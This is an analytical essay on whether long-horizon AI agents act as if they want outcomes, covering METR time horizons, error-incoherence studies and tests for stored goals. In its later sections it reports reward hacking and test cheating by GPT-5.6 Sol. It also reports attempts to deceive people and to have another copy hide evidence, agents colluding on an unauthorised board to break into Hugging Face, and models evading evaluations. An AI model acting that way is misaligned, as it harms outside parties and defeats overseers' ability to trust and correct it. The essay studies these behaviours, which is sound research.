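Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more probable one. It does this ten times before moving to the next block. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right.

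| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sharpening one token at a time | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any reward, better sampling produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning did on MATH500, and the cruder method produced two thirds of it. The comparison is less impressive for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. Sampling did much better than reinforcement learning there, but reinforcement learning had raised the MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6%. Sampling whole answers also takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

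Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, criticise the method for being computationally heavy and slow to converge. They argue that sharpening matters mainly at a few clustered points where the model is uncertain, so rewriting from random points wastes computation. Their version concentrates on the uncertain points. This fits the results from Venhoff's hybrids, which needed steering on only a small share of tokens. Good control of a chain of thought may therefore depend on relatively few decisions.

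Karan and Du's sampler compares possible continuations by how probable the text is, without information about whether the answer is right. That works when probable reasoning tends to be correct, as it does for competition problems. In the forty-hour search, if the usual approach can't settle the conjecture, a sampler like this would probably follow that approach even more closely, as voting would.

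### Do the errors share a direction?

If training on results had given models aims of their own, one might expect their failures to point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times each. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 7 every time has only bias. One that answers 4, 10 and 16 has only variance, since its average is right. One that answers 4, 7 and 10 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 6, so variance makes up 40% of its error. The researchers call this share "error-incoherence".

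Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This also held for long and short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error from variance stayed level or rose, and those results were noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, and a larger thinking budget reduced it slightly in most models.

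From this, Hägele and colleagues concluded in a blog summary that failures look more incoherent and less like systematic misalignment as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. RobertM criticized the summary in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, agreed about the broken model. But he thought a model whose errors were mostly variance would be much safer, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time.

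Another objection, from *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, is that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter in long attempts might then come from the questions rather than the models.

In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether errors were consistent across repeated attempts. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligent AI, and revised the blog post. Sohl-Dickstein still defended the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors as extremely robust.

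Even if that link holds, it is weak evidence about wanting. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times has a misconception, which is different from a goal. And a system with a steady aim can fail in many different ways. If ten copies ran the forty-hour search, some might get stuck on the direct route while others relied on a false lemma or ran out of time, even though every copy kept returning to the conjecture after setbacks.

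The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training on results, because it doesn't compare the same model before and after that training. A better test would train one copy of a base model by reward and another copy in some other way, then see whether they differ when a task offers a reason to go beyond the assignment. Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards in their tasks matched what people intended, and they worry that consistent errors could come to dominate where rewards don't match intentions. Soares's warning about training concerns that mismatch. The experiment didn't include the stronger models of 2026, which work for much longer.

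One of their side experiments is more informative about aims. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. In this toy setting, increasing size helped the networks learn the target faster than it helped them move toward it consistently.

### A habit or a drive?

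Training on results leaves a model with habits shaped by past results, like the cat's way of catching mice. An outcome-seeking drive also requires something in the model that favours a step because of the result the model expects from it. The signal that steers Venhoff's hybrids could be a set of habits, such as "after a long calculation, check", or it could also contain an estimate of how well the current route is going. The experiment is consistent with both possibilities.

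One could try to tell habit from a drive toward results by changing the value of a step while leaving the rest of the text alone. For instance, at hour 12 of a proof search, someone could add a note that the conjecture no longer depends on the lemma the system is about to check. A system running on habit would check the lemma anyway, while one that chose steps by their expected results would move on. If a system kept adjusting across many different changes like this, that would be fairly good evidence of a drive, though the drive might not extend beyond the assigned problem.

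The Countdown models provide some evidence. After Llama had learned all four habits, training with reward weakened its habit of working backwards from the target, which looks most like deliberate planning, and strengthened its habits of checking and backtracking. But checking in Countdown means comparing a total with the target and trying something else if they differ, which is a crude version of the thinking loop with a critic that scores each attempt by its result. On a generous reading, a model that learns to manage its reasoning does acquire a drive. However, the target comes from the puzzle, so changing it from 32 to 75 changes what the model steers toward.

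The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on the chain of thought to show such a critic's verdicts. When Qwen first began to improve, it wrote them out, for example noting that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it listed one combination after another until it reached the target, without writing verdicts.

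## Do long-running AI systems act as if they want results?

In 2023, Soares claimed that success at long tasks goes with wanting things. Nobody could check the claim then, because AI systems were poor at long tasks. Some systems now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day, and there is a record of how they behave while working.

### Two predictions

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares wrote that AI succeeding at long tasks without more wants, in the behavioural sense, would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". A reader replied with a falsifiable prediction that AI would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having general goals that hold across situations. The reader expected any agency to come mostly from the scaffold, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise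 its plan, carry it out and start again.

The reader also offered a bet. They were 70% confident that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blind judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore, and 85% confident that, if so, AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these give about a 60% chance of good novels from a tool-like AI. But the reader couldn't define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, so good novels alone could not have settled the bet. Someone else replied that the definition was almost the whole disagreement.

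The two predictions are also compatible. A system that recovers from setbacks on whatever conjecture a user names, then takes up the next one just as readily, would fit both. Soares would be wrong if systems succeeded at long, unpredictable tasks without recovering from setbacks, and the reader would be wrong if systems kept showing the same aim whatever they were assigned.

### How long a task can AI do?

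The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

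Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It would then complete 80% of 1-hour tasks, 67% of 2-hour tasks, 33% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, so the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

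| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR changed its tasks and corrected its method during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but those changes are far too small to explain the growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's first update of 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

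The latest time-horizon estimates are rough. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

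The measure suits Soares's argument fairly well. METR's typical long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Soares had this kind of surprise in mind. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since many people could share them out. So longer horizons are decent evidence that AI agents have got better at returning to a target after setbacks.

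But METR also gives the agents their goal. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and agents do worse when tasks are messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real research. Some of the companies' figures support him. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents independently completed 35% of research tasks that would take a programmer four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. A 12-hour horizon would suggest a success rate above half. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

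### One model, three horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids, instead of doing the task. In some runs, for example, the model obtained hidden information about how METR would check its answer.

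METR's estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs leaves METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and it judged from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

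The 11.3-hour figure describes how well the model reaches the result METR asked for, and the 270-hour figure describes how well it reaches a passing score by any route. If the model were aiming at the assigned result, the two should be close. Soares's other claim, that a system may come to pursue something that went along with its training target instead of the target itself, would predict a gap this large.

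There are two reasons not to read too much into the gap. First, METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold also affect how often a model cheats, and a firm, general aim of beating every checker would presumably depend less on wording. Second, a model could cheat out of habit, because similar shortcuts earned reward in training, without comparing the shortcut with an honest attempt. The cheating shows that the model often gets a high score in a way nobody intended, but not how the model chose that way.

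### Past the edge of the assignment

One reader of Soares's post objected that a chess program doesn't want to win in any sense that matters. It will find a way to checkmate from almost any position, but it does nothing if you turn over the board, because it doesn't represent the game as taking place in the real world. It persists only within the game. So one way to judge how far an AI agent's persistence extends is to see what it does when the limits of its task get in the way.

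Some agents have gone around those limits. OpenAI told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR describes them only in general terms. The model tried to get around restrictions and deceive people more often, and it tried to instruct another running copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI found some of these incidents by monitoring the model's use inside the company, so not all of them came from artificial tests.

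The largest case came in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

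The agents' reach was much wider than a chess program's. They treated the boundary of the test as something to get past, and they cooperated to do it. The case also counts against the part of the reader's prediction that placed agency in the scaffold. Software set the agents their task, but the shared board was not part of that setup, so the models supplied at least that part of the direction themselves.

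METR's finding about motive suggests a fairly narrow aim, though its narrowness did little to limit the harm. An agent that wants a good score on its current test has a reason to find out how the scorer works, and that reason can lead it into other people's computers even if it has no plan for the world beyond the test. Similarly, in the forty-hour proof search, the system's only reason to copy itself to a second machine was to settle one conjecture.

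About 500 agents didn't take part. They may have had other work, not seen the board, or declined. Without knowing which, we can't conclude from their absence that the models lacked a common aim.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. The model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training would push the model to hide its intentions there. But METR acknowledges that if the next model misbehaves much less, people will have to ask whether it has better aims or has learned to avoid getting caught.

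### Where long runs break down

The agents in these incidents were stubborn, but many others lose track of their task. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent wastes clicks along the way. To lengthen a task, they inserted steps that no agent could skip or joined several tasks together.

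In a study of more than 3,100 runs, agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models worked on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They succeeded less often as tasks got longer, but the length at which success dropped varied by setting. A simulated robot that reliably moved one coloured cube might fail completely at a three-step task, while web agents could handle three steps.

As tasks got longer, errors of planning and memory also became the main causes of failure. For example, an agent looking for the answer with the most votes on a web page forgot to sort by votes and reported an answer it had just seen. In a database task, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data. Other agents didn't notice that a command had failed and went on giving commands that relied on it.

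A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels on 40 runs. Agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people labelling the same runs agreed at only 0.61, so the line between, say, a planning error and a false assumption is partly a matter of opinion.

Small mistakes add up over a long run. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs a mistake completes 100 dependent steps only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the figure rises to about 90%. The ability to notice a mistake and return to the aim may therefore explain much of why some agents finish long tasks and others don't. An agent that overlooks a failed command is bad at long tasks and also shows little wanting in the behavioural sense. Soares's claim predicts these failures, but they can't show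 whether wanting must arise as agents improve.

Some failures are goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it received. Others are more worrying because the agent keeps the goal but loses a limit on it. Wang, Bai and colleagues include a category for agents that forget constraints they knew earlier. In the proof search, a system might still remember the conjecture at hour 30 but have lost the instruction to use only one computer. It would then break the rule without having wanted to, and better memory would be the remedy. An agent that ignores a constraint because it stands in the way needs a different remedy, though the two cases can look alike from the outside.

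In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to measure separately some of the abilities behind success on long tasks. They proposed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability develop before an agent can work well by itself for long periods, and wrote short, automatically generated tests for these abilities. Agents' scores on a simple adaptability test that borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8, and scores on one test of about ten steps tracked scores on many evaluations that take hundreds.

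Adaptability is close to what Soares says long tasks demand, so this result fits his argument. But it's a comparison across models, and stronger models tend to do better at everything, including tests unrelated to wanting. Brown and colleagues also call their results preliminary and say their predictions have large error bars.

Agents do worst when nobody can state the goal precisely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

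METR's newest update supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks in November that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes the weaker performance on these tasks to training, because reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to take.

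The explanation that models learned to persist from training on checkable results bears on whether they want outcomes, as well as on what they can do. If it is right, models should persist most on tasks where results can be checked and less on others, which is roughly the pattern so far. A capable agent may work tirelessly on an engineering problem and still have no good sense of which result would be worth having.

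### One assignment or many?

There is strong evidence that agents act as if they want results within a single run. They complete tasks full of unforeseen faults, and the better they do this, the more they look like systems that keep returning to a target. Soares's prediction has held up in this sense, but it was easier to satisfy than the reader's prediction because it is nearly true by definition.

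The evidence that agents carry goals from one assignment to the next is much weaker. Neither METR's time horizons nor the failure studies could reveal such a goal, since each run starts with a new task and ends when the task does. The closest case is GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to have another copy hide evidence, because it involved a different running copy. But the model may only have been trying to protect its own run.

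However, an aim can recur without any memory passing between runs, because every copy of a model has the same trained parameters. If training gave the model a liking for high scores, every copy would bring that liking to each new task. This would be the kind of general goal that the reader expected AI to do without.

There are some signs of such an aim. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on enough tasks to distort METR's whole estimate, and the agents in the July attack seemed to want to know how their test worked. One critic of Soares's post had expected something like this, because he thought training was likely to produce systems that want reward. But these signs come mainly from tests, where there is a scorer to take an interest in. It would be stronger evidence if a model looked for a way to be graded during ordinary work that nobody was grading.

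Another reader of Soares's post compared wants that come and go to a business that makes apple pies, which may start when pies are profitable and close when they aren't, without trying to preserve itself. The reader thought that many human wants behave like this. Someone else replied that the people running the business have more lasting wants, such as money, status and providing for their families, and that the pies only serve those. An AI system's goal of settling this week's conjecture looks like one of these temporary wants. Nobody has shown whether current models have anything like the lasting wants behind it, and the strongest candidate so far is the score.

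### How to tell a stored goal from an apparent one

Watching more runs won't settle this because, as one comment on Soares's post noted, every possible sequence of actions maximises some measure of value if one can choose the measure afterwards. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead proposes tests that intervene in a system. They aim to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. The paper's framework covers simple physical systems, organisms and AI.

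A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever you put it, so it looks as though it has a goal. But nothing in the marble or the bowl represents the bottom as a target. A thermostat also brings a room back to the same temperature, but its dial stores the goal, since changing the dial alone makes the same heater and sensor bring the room to a different temperature.

A language model's instructions work somewhat like the dial. Replacing the conjecture in the proof search's task file would show how much of the search's direction comes from its instructions. Finding a goal stored in the model itself requires holding the instructions fixed or making them irrelevant. Some tests that could do this for the proof search appear below, with the result each explanation would predict.

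| Intervention | If the goal comes only from the instructions | If the model stores its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fresh copy an unrelated task, with the old conjecture mentioned in passing | Works on the new task | Keeps returning to the conjecture |
| Give many unrelated tasks, each with the same chance to see how the checker works | Looks only where the task calls for it | Looks in nearly all of them |
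| Tell the system truthfully that nobody will score this run | Works as before | Works less, if the stored goal is a score |
| Change the model's internal activity where researchers think a goal is stored | Little change in aim | Pursues a different result with the same skill |

The last test would come closest to turning the thermostat's dial. It is also the hardest, because researchers must first find the representation they want to change. The paper's research programme includes locating and controlling such representations. A change that only made the model worse at everything would prove nothing, since damaging the heater also changes the room's temperature.

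METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates a weakness in the other tests. The model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. A model that recognises a test for stored goals could answer as if it had none, either to protect a goal or only because it had learned what evaluators like to see. Its answers would be the same in either case. METR thinks that ruling out learned evasion is impossible in a traditional evaluation before release, and would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.
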